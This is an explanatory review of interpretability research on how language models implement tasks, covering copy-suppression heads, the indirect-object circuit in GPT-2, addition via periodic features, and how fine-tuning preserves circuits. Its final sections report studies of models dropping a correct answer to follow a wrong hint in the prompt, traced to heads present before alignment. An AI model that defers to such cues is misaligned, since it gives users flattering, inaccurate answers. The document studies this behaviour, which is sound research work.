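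The tiny models use suppression mainly because a recent letter rarely comes next in their data. GPT-2 can't rely on such a rule, because a recent word is often a good guess. Instead, L10H7 corrects predictions that the model has made too confidently, and the size of the correction depends on the prediction. The tiny models' correction is fixed in their weights, but their direct path also offsets indiscriminate copying by the heads, so suppression makes copying more accurate in both kinds of model.

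Language models also suppress tokens for reasons closer to those in the tiny models. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) examines questions with several correct answers, which a model has to list one after another. It reports that attention in the final layers lowers the logits of answers the model has already given, and that late MLP layers strengthen this effect. An answer already on the list should not come next, just as a recent letter rarely comes next in the toy task. However, the MLP layers also use the earlier answers to help find new ones, which the toy task doesn't require.

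### Does suppression need many heads per token?

GPT-2 small has heads that suppress tokens, even though it has only 144 heads for about 50,000 tokens, or one for every 350. The experimenter had expected elimination to matter little in general models because they have far fewer heads per token than the tiny ones. But L10H7 applies the same rule to most of the vocabulary, and its attention selects which token to suppress, so it doesn't need a separate rule for each token.

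Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) tested this more directly in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*. They trained one-layer attention-only models with two heads and 52 tokens to sort lists of ten numbers. When neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists were 4.7 apart on average, the heads divided the numbers between them and both copied. When the average gap was about 2.2, one head copied and the other came to suppress copying. The number of heads and the vocabulary were the same in both cases, so the training data must have caused the difference.

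Suppression made the sorting model more confident, whereas L10H7 makes GPT-2 less confident. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that such heads calibrate copying in general, reducing confidence when the model is often wrong and increasing it when the model is usually right. The sorting model's two heads are in the same layer, so the suppressing head can't respond to the copying head's output, whereas L10H7 responds to the output of earlier layers. In this respect, the sorting model is closer to the tiny models than to GPT-2.

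The guess is still reasonable for blind elimination among equally likely tokens, but the number of heads per token poorly predicts whether suppression will be useful for correcting a model's own copying.

### How far the finding reaches

L10H7, the head analyzed in full, is in a model with about 120 million parameters. Evidence from larger models is less detailed. In GPT-2 medium, the two heads that stood out most in a version of the QK test were among the three most negative heads on IOI. McDougall and colleagues also found heads that behave like copy-suppression heads in a Pythia model with over 6 billion parameters and in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models.

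In Llama 2, individual heads have much smaller effects, possibly because models with more heads spread the work among them. Some heads suppress copied tokens in ordinary text but do not show anti-induction on random tokens, so they may be more specialised than L10H7. On IOI, the researchers found no clear division between heads that promote the right name and heads that suppress it, and they suspect that Llama 2 solves the task differently. They say they do not understand the mechanism of copy suppression in these larger models.

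Dahiya and Blondin looked for related patterns in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, two separately trained GPT-2 models and OLMo-1B. In the largest Pythia models and OLMo, disrupting the model's internal state at the repeated name helped the model early in training and hurt it at the end. This is consistent with a change from harmful copying to useful suppression, but does not show that the same heads or steps are responsible. In the two GPT-2 models, they found heads that had almost no effect early in training and later suppressed the wrong name, but the head differed between the two models.

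Researchers have identified individual suppressing heads only in models with at most 13 billion parameters, so saying that the full GPT-3 had them would be an extrapolation. A comparison of Llama 2 and Code Llama could start with L26H28, one of the clearest copy-suppression heads in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. It would also have to include other heads, because if many heads contribute to copy suppression, others could offset a change in one.

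## Does a small model trained on one task find the algorithm a large model uses?

On indirect object identification (IOI) and addition, small models trained only on the task use some of the same components as larger language models trained on ordinary text, but combine them differently. These tasks are good test cases because researchers have reverse-engineered both kinds of model on each.

### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

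In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" when a sentence mentions Mary and John and then continues "John gave a drink to". They built the prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time.

They worked backwards from the output using path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to another. This led them to a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups. Five of the groups produce the answer:

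1. Previous-token heads record, at the token after the first "John", that "John" came just before it.
2. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", and induction heads attend to the token after it. Both signal that the name is a repeat and where it first occurred.
3. At the end of the prompt, four S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") attend to the second "John" and pick up this signal. Their output enters the queries of the next group and steers its attention away from "John".
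4. Three name-mover heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

The other two groups are the two negative name movers, which include the copy-suppression head L10H7, and the eight backup name movers. When Wang and colleagues removed all three regular name movers, the backups took over and the model's preference for the correct name fell by only 5%.

The circuit finds the names, discards the repeated one and outputs the other. Its induction heads show that heads with the same attention pattern can do different jobs. Induction heads usually promote the token they attend to, but in this circuit they don't, and the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John".

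The researchers reported 87% faithfulness, but their account has gaps. A search for weak points turned up sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. The MLP layers are also unexplained. Removing any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of those layers together destroyed the ability.

### Two heads that add and subtract

In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny models from scratch on a symbolic version of the task. Each sequence has a start marker, two different names, one of those names again, a second marker and the answer. After "John, Mary, John", the answer is "Mary". With six names, there are only 60 possible sequences. The models have an eight-dimensional residual stream and no MLP layers.

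A one-layer model with one head gives each of the two names a probability of about 50%. Its head attends to both about equally and copies both, so it narrows the answer down to two names without choosing between them. With two heads, the model is always right. The first head adds both names, and the second adds the right name and subtracts the wrong one:

$$(\text{Mary} + \text{John}) + (\text{Mary} - \text{John}) = 2 \times \text{Mary}$$

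The division of labour is not quite this clean, because the second head's output also contains some of the sum.

The fixed template allows an even simpler description. A model can add the names in the first two places and subtract the name in the third, which always leaves the answer, without having to detect a repeat. One of Adhikari's tests fits this description. When all names had the same embedding, so that only their positions differed, the first head still attended to the first two places and the second mainly to the third.

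Adhikari says the second head does more than this, because on average it also attends to whichever of the first two names is not repeated. But a one-layer model always forms the same query at the second marker, so for a given pair of names, the third name can't change the ratio of attention between the first and second. The averages can still shift, since attention is divided among all three positions, but the head can't be selecting the unrepeated name.

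GPT-2 small could not use this shortcut, because names can appear at any position in ordinary text. In this respect, the two-head model resembles the tiny letter models, which learned to count back five places because their block length never changed. Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be needlessly complex because those models have to learn many tasks at once. The variety of sentences in ordinary text might be enough to explain the difference, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. It also couldn't test the model on unseen data, because every training batch contained all 60 sequences.

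A second model, with two layers of one head each, was trained on the same 60 sequences as the one-layer model but learned a different algorithm, closer to GPT-2's. At the repeated name, its first head attends to different places depending on which name is repeated, and its second head uses that head's output. Removing this output from the second head's queries destroyed almost all of the model's accuracy, and removing it from the values did nearly as much damage. Removing it from the keys mattered much less. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads likewise act on the name movers' queries and receive their own information mainly through their values.

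### The same circuit at different sizes

Small models trained on ordinary text are a better guide to large models than small models trained on one task. Tigges and colleagues tracked Pythia models over 300 billion tokens of training on four tasks: IOI, choosing "he" or "she" for a named person, subject–verb agreement, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. They measured performance in models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and extracted circuits from those with up to 2.8 billion.

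All but the smallest model eventually performed about equally well, and they learned each task after a similar number of tokens. Beyond a certain size, larger models didn't learn faster. On IOI, the two largest models learned at about the same rate as the 160-million-parameter model, and more slowly than the models between them in size. Name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in IOI performance.

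Individual heads changed roles even after a model had learned the task. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over such roles, and performance held steady.

To find out whether the algorithm changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked out this model's IOI circuit at the end of training. They then measured how much each step mattered earlier in training and in larger models. For example, they compared the damage from ablating the S-inhibition heads with the damage from ablating everything that feeds into the name movers. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, and they didn't change suddenly once the circuit had formed. The smallest model to learn the task lacked the duplicate-token heads that the larger ones had.

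This is good evidence that the main steps stay the same across a roughly seventeenfold increase in model size. It is weaker evidence that nothing else changes, because a score of 50% is compatible with other mechanisms working alongside the known one, and circuits tended to have more components in larger models. The tasks are easy enough for small models, and Tigges and colleagues warn that harder ones may allow more varied solutions. The result also may not extend to other model families, since all the models tested share a design and a training set, and Sun and Toneva found low scores between GPT-2 and Pythia.

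GPT-Neo, an open model whose smallest version is about the size of GPT-2 small, may differ more. Informal work suggests that it solves IOI largely through MLP layers that build on each other's output. Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. GPT-Neo could help test this because it was reportedly trained without dropout. In informal ablations, some of its heads still compensated for others, though less strongly. The evidence on GPT-Neo is thin, but if these findings hold, two models of about the same size, both trained on general text, can solve the same task with different kinds of component.

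### Addition as rotation

The best-understood small models do modular addition, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 8 + 6 is 2 on a 12-hour clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer trained on it. The model turns each number into a rotation and combines the rotations. On the clock, each hour is 30°, so 8 is 240° and 6 is 180°. Together they make 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is 2 o'clock.

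A network can't rotate anything directly, but it can multiply and add sines and cosines. For a modulus $p$ and a whole number $k$, let $w = 2\pi k/p$. The model represents $a$ as $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, does the same for $b$, and combines them with identities such as

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

It then gives each candidate answer $c$ a logit that depends on $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. This is largest when $c$ is the right answer.

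A single frequency $k$ separates the right answer from its neighbours by only a narrow margin. With $k = 1$ on the 12-hour clock, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.87. Adding a second wave with $k = 5$ raises the right answer's score to 2, and no other answer scores more than 1. The trained models used three to eight frequencies, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). The algorithm later became known as the Clock.

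Even small models don't all learn the same algorithm. Changing the training settings can produce a different mechanism, such as one that researchers call the Pizza. The findings also depend on when in training the model is examined. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) describes how the model first memorises its training examples, then gradually forms the general circuit, and only then removes the memorised answers.

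Researchers can also miss a familiar algorithm by looking for it in the wrong form. Small models trained on modular multiplication seemed to need every possible frequency, which suggested a different and messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) writes each number as a power of a fixed number and relabels it by its exponent. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5. Multiplication becomes addition of exponents, and under this relabelling the model uses only a few frequencies, as in the familiar algorithm.

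### The helix in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the Clock algorithm in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the models all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

The researchers found that the models represent a number as a point on a generalised helix. The helix combines a straight line, along which larger numbers lie further out, with four circles, on which positions repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Nine values describe the point: one for the line, and a sine and a cosine for each circle.

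In the sum 27 + 15, for example, 27 sits at 252° on the circle of 10 (the same place as 7) and 15 sits at 180°, because each unit is 36°. The angles add up to 432°, which is 72° past a full turn, so the answer ends in 2. On the circle of 100, each unit is only 3.6°. The angles there add up to 151.2°, which is the position of 42, but a small error would turn this into 41 or 43. The circle of 10 corrects such errors because its positions are further apart. Both circles place 42 and 142 at the same point, so the line is needed to distinguish them.

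In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, bring the two numbers to the last token. MLP layers 14–18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19–27 turn it into an answer. To test whether the model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a number's real activation with its position on the fitted helix. This restored the right answer's logit about 86% as well as the real activation did, and better than a general-purpose summary of the same size did. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect.

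The evidence strongly supports the helix as a representation, at least for numbers that fit in one token. The algorithm is less certain because Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the MLP layers combine two helices into one, so the trigonometric identity remains a hypothesis for these models. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama than in the other two models. On several other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than the general-purpose summary, so the models probably represent numbers in additional ways.

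### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) had reached a different conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. It argued that these models do arithmetic with many simple rules, each carried out by individual MLP neurons, rather than with a single algorithm. On "226 − 68 =", for example, one neuron in Llama 3 8B is active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of all numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to features such as whether the first number is even. Their small contributions add up to give 158 the highest logit.

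In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer were enough for each operation, and Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of them to a type of rule. Disabling all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. But the labels are approximate, because the researchers chose the types by looking at activation patterns and counted a neuron as a match if it overlapped with the rule by more than 60%.

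The two accounts overlap more than they first appear to. A neuron that responds to even answers follows a wave with a period of 2, and one that responds to answers ending in 2 follows a wave with a period of 10. Neurons that respond to a range of answers serve the same function as the line and the largest circle. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such periodic features exist but consider them only part of the mechanism. The accounts differ mainly on whether the model computes the sum as one intermediate result that later layers read, or produces the answer only by adding up the contributions of many neurons.

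### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence on both disputes. It tests Llama 3.1 8B on questions such as which month is six months after August. The model represents months on a circle, as a small model trained on modular addition might, so it could plausibly answer by rotating August halfway round.

The large model uses a different algorithm from the small one. To find the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers. When researchers patched the model's internal result for "6+8=" into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Patching from the August question into a sum made it output 14, or sometimes 114. For many questions the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, patching showed that it had computed the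 right sum, 30, but failed to convert it to a month.

The periods are also those of ordinary decimal addition, such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than 12. Feucht and colleagues traced the calculation to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons. The neurons fall into clusters that each compute the sum for one period, and the model also uses them for weekdays, hours and plain addition. This is evidence that at least this model computes an intermediate sum, though it does so in individual neurons. Steering the answer through the periodic features required making them ten times stronger than normal, so later layers may also use other information.

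A researcher who had studied only small modular-addition models would have correctly guessed that Llama uses sines and cosines, but would have guessed the wrong algorithm. A model trained only on months would not need to learn decimal addition first, whereas Llama needs decimal addition for other tasks and can reuse it for months.

### The same network with and without pretraining

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, tested the effect of prior training. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on sums of two numbers up to 260, and trained the same architecture from random weights on the same sums. The fine-tuned model got 99.74% of unseen sums right, and the one trained from scratch got 94.44%.

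The two models also computed the answer differently. The fine-tuned model combined a rough estimate with exact information about remainders, such as whether the answer was even and what its last digit was. Its MLP layers used long waves to supply most of the estimate, and its attention layers used short waves to supply most of the remainder information. Filtering the long waves out of the MLP layers cut accuracy to 35.89% and produced answers that were off by 10, 50 or 100. Filtering the short waves out of the attention layers cut accuracy to 78.36% and produced answers that were off by less than 6. The model trained from scratch had no such short waves. It only estimated the answer and was often off by 1.

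The useful features came from the number embeddings. Trained on the sums from scratch, GPT-2 small reached only 53.95% accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues gave it a pretrained model's embeddings, froze them and started all the other weights at random, it reached 100% with each of five random seeds. In this case, pretraining supplied only a representation from which training could build an addition circuit.

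This result further weakens the argument from the tiny letter models to Codex. The tiny models started from random weights, and the version of GPT-2 XL that also started from random weights failed to learn the more precise method. A fine-tuned model starts with representations that can lead it to a different algorithm, even when it is trained on the same data.

A model trained from scratch does sometimes learn the periodic method. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that this depends on how the model splits numbers into tokens. When a sum spans several tokens, the model has to work out each part modulo 1,000, and it develops circular representations. When each number is a single token, as in the GPT-2 experiments, the result varies with the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights.

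Fu and colleagues also show that periodic patterns alone are poor evidence of a shared algorithm. Number embeddings in every language model they examined had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, but so did a count of how often each number occurs in the training text. They also trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, on the same text. The LSTM's embeddings had the stronger peak at 10, yet a simple classifier could read a number's last digit only from the transformer's. An intervention, such as Zhou and colleagues' filtering, is needed to show that a model uses these patterns.

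The same caution applies to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose internals outsiders can't inspect. When these models got the sums wrong, their answers were always off by a multiple of 10. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the models use similar features. The pattern fits their account, but any method that handles the last digit separately would produce the same errors.

### Should researchers study toy models or narrow tasks?

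These cases bear on whether studying a real model on a narrow task teaches much more than training a toy model on that task and interpreting it. Some researchers doubt that it does, including one at Redwood Research, where Wang and colleagues did the IOI study. Sentences in the exact IOI form are rare in ordinary text, so training puts little pressure on GPT-2 to be good at them in particular.

Chris Olah of Anthropic, who worked on the 2021 framework for transformer circuits, objects to narrow explanations more generally. He wants to know whether a model will be safe in untested situations, and an explanation based on one kind of prompt may fail elsewhere. He worries less about incomplete explanations than about misleading ones. Large models seem to use superposition, which means they store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap, so a component that appears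 to do one job on a narrow set of prompts may mostly do others.

Olah once studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions, and found interesting patterns. When he returned to ordinary text, the components he thought he understood were often mainly doing something else. He describes the investigation as casual, so it illustrates how this kind of error can happen but doesn't establish how common it is.

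His objection doesn't favour the large model, and he might prefer the toy, because a researcher can check an explanation of the toy against all of its training data. It remains unclear how much the toy resembles a real model.

The IOI circuit partly supports his worry. Wang and colleagues added a second mention of the right name, in a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", before the sentence the model had to complete. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the usual prompts. An extra mention of "John" didn't cause this problem. The circuit suggested this weakness, because it identifies the wrong name by its repetition. But the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis could not have revealed because its prompts never repeated that name. L10H7 is a clearer case because it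 looked like a head for suppressing names until researchers examined it on ordinary text.

Addition gives some evidence on the other side, because the 28 neurons in Llama do the same job for sums, months, weekdays and hours. An explanation based on sums alone would have held for all four. These tasks are still narrow compared with ordinary text, where the neurons may have other uses. The months study also shows a practical use for toy models. The small Clock models supplied a specific hypothesis, and patching in the large model showed which part of it was wrong.

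## Does fine-tuning keep the circuits a model already has?

Fine-tuning keeps the model's existing circuits in most of the cases researchers have examined. Fine-tuned models still rely largely on the heads that did the same job in the base model, and some abilities that fine-tuning appears to erase come back after a little further training. However, the cases are not very varied, because nearly all involve tasks the base model could already do.

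### The boxes task

Fine-tuning a model on arithmetic can also make it better at tracking which object is in which box. Nikhil Prakash and colleagues investigated why in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, which introduced cross-model activation patching. Each of their prompts describes seven boxes labeled with random letters and ends with an incomplete sentence about one of them, as in "The lamp is in Box R, the coin is in Box D, ... Box R contains the". The right answer is "lamp". Choosing randomly among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time.

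The description names the object before the box, while the question names the box first. Prakash and colleagues chose this order so that a model could not answer by finding the same text earlier and copying what came next. In the description, "Box R" is followed by a comma, so an induction head would copy the comma instead of the object.

The base model was Llama-7B, from the generation before Llama 2. They compared it with three fine-tuned versions:

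- Vicuna-7B learned from conversations that users had shared.
- Goat-7B learned from computer-generated arithmetic problems through LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them.
- FLoat-7B learned from the same arithmetic problems as Goat, but its training changed all the weights.

The researchers found the circuit in Llama by using path patching on 300 prompts and then discarding heads that contributed less than 1%. This left 72 heads in four groups, which work as follows in the example above.

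1. At the "R" in the description, five structure-reader heads gather information from the words around it.
2. At the "R" in the question, 20 position-detector heads pick up this information and identify where in the description the right object is.
3. At the last token, seven position-transmitter heads bring the position there.
4. Also at the last token, 40 value-fetcher heads use the position to attend to "lamp" and copy it to the output.

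The count of 72 includes a head once for each token position where it works. The paper lists 67 different heads, out of 1,024 in the model.

The circuit passes along the object's position and looks up the object itself only at the end. Prakash and colleagues tested this by patching in activations from a second prompt with different boxes and objects. If the answer to the second prompt was the third object in its list, patching the position heads made the model output the third object in the original list. Patching the value fetchers instead made it output the object from the second prompt. The researchers could not establish what the structure readers do and named them after their attention patterns.

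It is also unclear what "position" means here. The model may be counting object-box pairs instead of tokens, since filler text at the start of the second prompt interfered with the patch less than an extra mention of other boxes did.

### The same heads in the fine-tuned models

Prakash and colleagues then kept the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models and mean-ablated every other head. The table gives the results on 500 prompts.

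| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy with the 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | (base model) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Faithfulness in this study is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's. Subtracting the 14% accuracy expected from guessing lowers the scores for Goat and FLoat only slightly, to 0.87 and 0.85. Random sets with the same number of heads got almost no answers right, so the number of heads alone does not explain the high scores.

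The 72 heads also do better in Goat and FLoat than in Llama, where they were found. Fine-tuning must therefore have improved either these heads or the information they receive. The experiment doesn't show which, because it left all the MLP layers in place. A circuit of attention heads can score well even if fine-tuning has changed the MLP layers considerably.

The 72 heads do not account for all of the arithmetic models' accuracy, so Prakash and colleagues repeated the search in Goat and FLoat. Each search found a circuit of 175 heads, in the same four groups and with the same functions. They describe these circuits as approximately containing the original one, and conclude that fine-tuning added heads to it. This somewhat overstates the overlap, since each larger circuit contains only 54 of the original 72 heads in their original groups. Those 54 include all five structure readers but only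 27 of the 40 value fetchers.

The growth from 72 to 175 heads is also weaker evidence of new components than it looks. Path patching ranks heads but does not determine how many to include. The researchers started with 90 heads in Llama and 200 in each arithmetic model, then pruned 18 and 25. Much of the difference in size therefore comes from the starting numbers.

Some of the extra heads were evidently useful before fine-tuning. When Prakash and colleagues ran Goat's circuit in Llama, its accuracy was 0.77, compared with 0.66 for the full Llama model, so some heads outside the circuit must lower Llama's accuracy. They suspect that these are negative heads, like those that suppress the right name in indirect object identification (IOI). *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that one circuit for a boxes task in Gemma-2-2B also did better than the full model.

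Arithmetic training may also have weakened heads that were interfering, which could explain part of Goat's advantage. The experiments don't test this explanation, and FLoat's circuit gives it less support, since that circuit reached only 0.69 in Llama.

### What the arithmetic training improved

Prakash and colleagues used cross-model activation patching to compare the models more directly. They ran Goat and Llama on the same prompt and replaced the outputs of one group of heads in Llama with Goat's. Llama performed as well as Goat when it received Goat's value-fetcher outputs, and improved substantially when it received Goat's position-transmitter outputs. Patching outputs from FLoat into Llama produced the same pattern.

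That the patches work is good evidence that the models still encode positions and objects in the same way, as the method assumes.

The researchers attribute the improvement to the transmitters sending better information about position and the value fetchers writing a better representation of the object. The evidence about the value fetchers is harder to interpret because they come last in the circuit, so patching them also carries over any improvement in earlier heads or MLP layers. The gain from patching the transmitters shows that at least some of the improvement occurs before the last step.

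### Longer training on a single task

Arithmetic training affected the boxes circuit only as a side effect. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili studied fine-tuning on the same task that a known circuit performs. They trained GPT-2 small on IOI sentences for up to 100 passes through the data and searched for the circuit again at several points.

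Fine-tuning made the model far more confident in the right name. Its logit for that name exceeded the one for the repeated name by 6.3 after one epoch and by 26.8 after 100. The original circuit's heads still produced most of this difference. They fell short of the newly found circuit by 2.2 logits out of 11.5 after three epochs, and by only 0.41 out of 26.7 after 100.

The additional heads took on roles that already existed in the circuit. One backup name mover, L10H10, became a regular name mover, and its direct contribution to the answer rose from 0.4 to 1.8. Chhabra and colleagues found no new kind of mechanism, even after 100 epochs.

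Fine-tuning on one narrow task also strengthened the negative name movers, even though they lower the logit of the right answer. This may be partly because one of them, L10H7, is the copy-suppression head, which has more to suppress when the name movers copy the right name more strongly.

The researchers also fine-tuned the model on sentences with wrong endings. In one version, each sentence ended in a name that had not appeared earlier, so copying a name from the sentence was never right. After three epochs, the main name movers had stopped copying the right name, and the damage was mostly confined to heads in the existing circuit. When they retrained this model on correct sentences, the original mechanisms returned within a few epochs. This quick recovery suggests that much of the circuit was still there.

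### Abilities that only seem lost

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, studied this kind of recovery in models whose abilities they knew in advance. They made some with Tracr, a library that compiles a short program into a transformer's weights. Others had about 3 million parameters and learned to count and locate letters in strings from an artificial grammar.

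In the main experiment, the researchers took models that could count the letter "a" in a string and fine-tuned them to count "b" instead. In some runs, they added a shortcut by making every string in the fine-tuning data contain exactly one more "b" than "a", so a model could get the right answer by counting "a" and adding one. After this training, the small models often failed when asked to count "a", as if they had lost the ability.

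Removing 5 to 15 neurons was enough to bring back the models' ability to do the old task, but it made them worse at the new one. Jain and colleagues chose the neurons whose removal should help most with the old task, so some recovery was likely, but the small number needed is striking. In a compiled model, removing a single weight could raise accuracy on the old task by more than 60%. A simple classifier could also still predict the number of "a"s from the small models' intermediate layers.

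Fine-tuning made a small change, which the researchers call a "wrapper". The model still carries out the old computation, and the wrapper adjusts the result to suit the new task.

They also measured how quickly further training on the old task restored it, a test they call reverse fine-tuning. The speed depended on what the model had seen in pretraining:

- When counting "b" had been common in pretraining, the models counted "a" correctly again after 100 to 1,000 steps.
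- When it had been rare, they needed about 3,000 steps.
- A comparison model that had learned only to count "b" needed about 4,500 steps to learn to count "a", and a higher learning rate (the size of each change to the weights).

The head start in the harder case is modest, at about a third of the training. A model recovered about as fast when the researchers had trained it to give wrong answers on the old task.

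A test on children's stories is closer to ordinary language. Jain and colleagues pretrained models with 91 million parameters to write stories with requested features, such as a plot twist, and then fine-tuned them in several ways to stop writing twists. Some attempts hardly worked, and one model still put a twist in 69% of its stories. The two most informative models dropped to 12%, the same share as a comparison model pretrained without any twist stories. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, the two models reached 44% and 56%, compared with 31% for the comparison model. After 300 steps, they reached 81% and 69%, compared with 44%.

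In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) report a related effect in much larger models. When fine-tuned models receive the base model's activations at a middle layer, they tend to return to the base model's behaviour while still producing fluent text. Sharma and Trivedi caution that this alone does not show where fine-tuning changed the model, because the later layers may also have changed but be unable to override the activations they receive.

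Fine-tuning can destroy an ability if it changes the weights enough. In Jain and colleagues' compiled models, the highest learning rate damaged the counting mechanism so badly that reverse fine-tuning did not restore it. Most of their experiments used learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than in pretraining, as is common in practice. Their wrapper finding therefore comes mainly from fairly gentle fine-tuning and may not apply to Codex, which was fine-tuned much more heavily.

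Fine-tuning can remove an ability under one instruction but not under another. Jain and colleagues gave a small model three different symbols that all meant "count", and used only one of them in fine-tuning. Afterwards, the model could no longer count "a" when given that symbol, but it still counted perfectly with the other two if counting "b" had been common enough in pretraining. Testing a model with one form of prompt is therefore not enough to show whether fine-tuning has changed a circuit.

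### Following a hint

In *Many Biases, One Circuit* (October 2026), Gupta, Zhang and Jin looked for the source of language models' tendency to give up a right answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. They gave models from six families multiple-choice questions with a cue such as "I think the answer is B", where B is wrong. Other cues included a fake earlier answer by the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, and a mislabeled example in the prompt.

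A common explanation is that models learn to follow such cues during alignment, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. If so, alignment might have created a circuit for following them.

Gupta and colleagues first looked for the circuit in aligned models. They took questions on which a cue had changed the answer from right to wrong, and replaced the outputs of eight heads with the outputs those heads gave on the same question without the cue. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, this reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers across all four kinds of cue. Doing the same with random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. The circuit is less concentrated in the larger Qwen-2.5-14B, where replacing the outputs of the best eight heads reversed 44%.

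All of these heads exist in the base models, and several results suggest that they already did the same job there. Most of the base models followed cues when given the questions as plain text. On questions that both versions of Llama-3.1-8B could answer without a cue, the base model switched to the wrong answer 75% of the time and the aligned model 58%.

The researchers also copied the base model's query and output weights for six of the circuit's heads into Tulu-3-8B, an openly documented assistant made from the same Llama base. Tulu then gave the cued answer on 81–82% of the test prompts, compared with 80% before. Copying weights avoids the problem with patching the value fetchers in the boxes study, because it doesn't carry over what earlier layers computed. The result shows that the copied weights don't account for the difference between the two models. It doesn't rule out that fine-tuning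 changed these heads in ways that don't affect how the model responds to cues.

### Two hundred examples

If the base models already follow cues, aligned models may seem worse only because of how researchers test them. Base models answer few questions correctly in chat format, which marks the turns of a user and an assistant, so they have few right answers to give up. Comparing the models in this format makes it look as if alignment created the tendency to follow cues.

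Gupta and colleagues tested how much training it takes to bring the tendency out in chat format. They fine-tuned the Llama base model on about 200 ordinary user-assistant exchanges that contained no cues. The model then gave the cued answer on 86% to 94% of test prompts, up from roughly 20%. The version of Tulu trained on 939,000 examples reached 80%. Resetting the eight heads from the aligned Llama model reversed 54% to 73% of the changed answers.

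Two hundred examples about code had nearly the same effect. Models trained on them gave the cued answer on 81% to 91% of the prompts, and resetting the eight heads reversed 37% to 58% of the changed answers. So training on code brought out a behaviour unrelated to code, partly through heads the base model already had. However, the code examples came from the same collection of assistant data, so the chat format may matter more than their subject. The briefly trained models were also less accurate than Tulu. Without a cue, those trained on 200 ordinary examples answered about half of the questions correctly, compared with 73% for Tulu.

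The strongest evidence that the circuit predates alignment comes from the unmodified base model. When the researchers placed eight ordinary exchanges in chat format before each question, the model gave the cued answer 69% of the time instead of 22%. In a larger set of questions, resetting six of the circuit's heads in the base model reversed about half of the answers that had changed. The same eight exchanges without the user and assistant labels did not make the model more responsive to cues.

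### A small change late in training

The developers of Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 published their models after each stage of alignment, and Gupta and colleagues compared the last two stages. Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and the reinforcement learning that follows rewards answers that a program can check. The cue's effect on the probability of the wrong answer was larger after reinforcement learning in 12 of 13 comparisons, but the increases were small, from about 1 to 12 percentage points.

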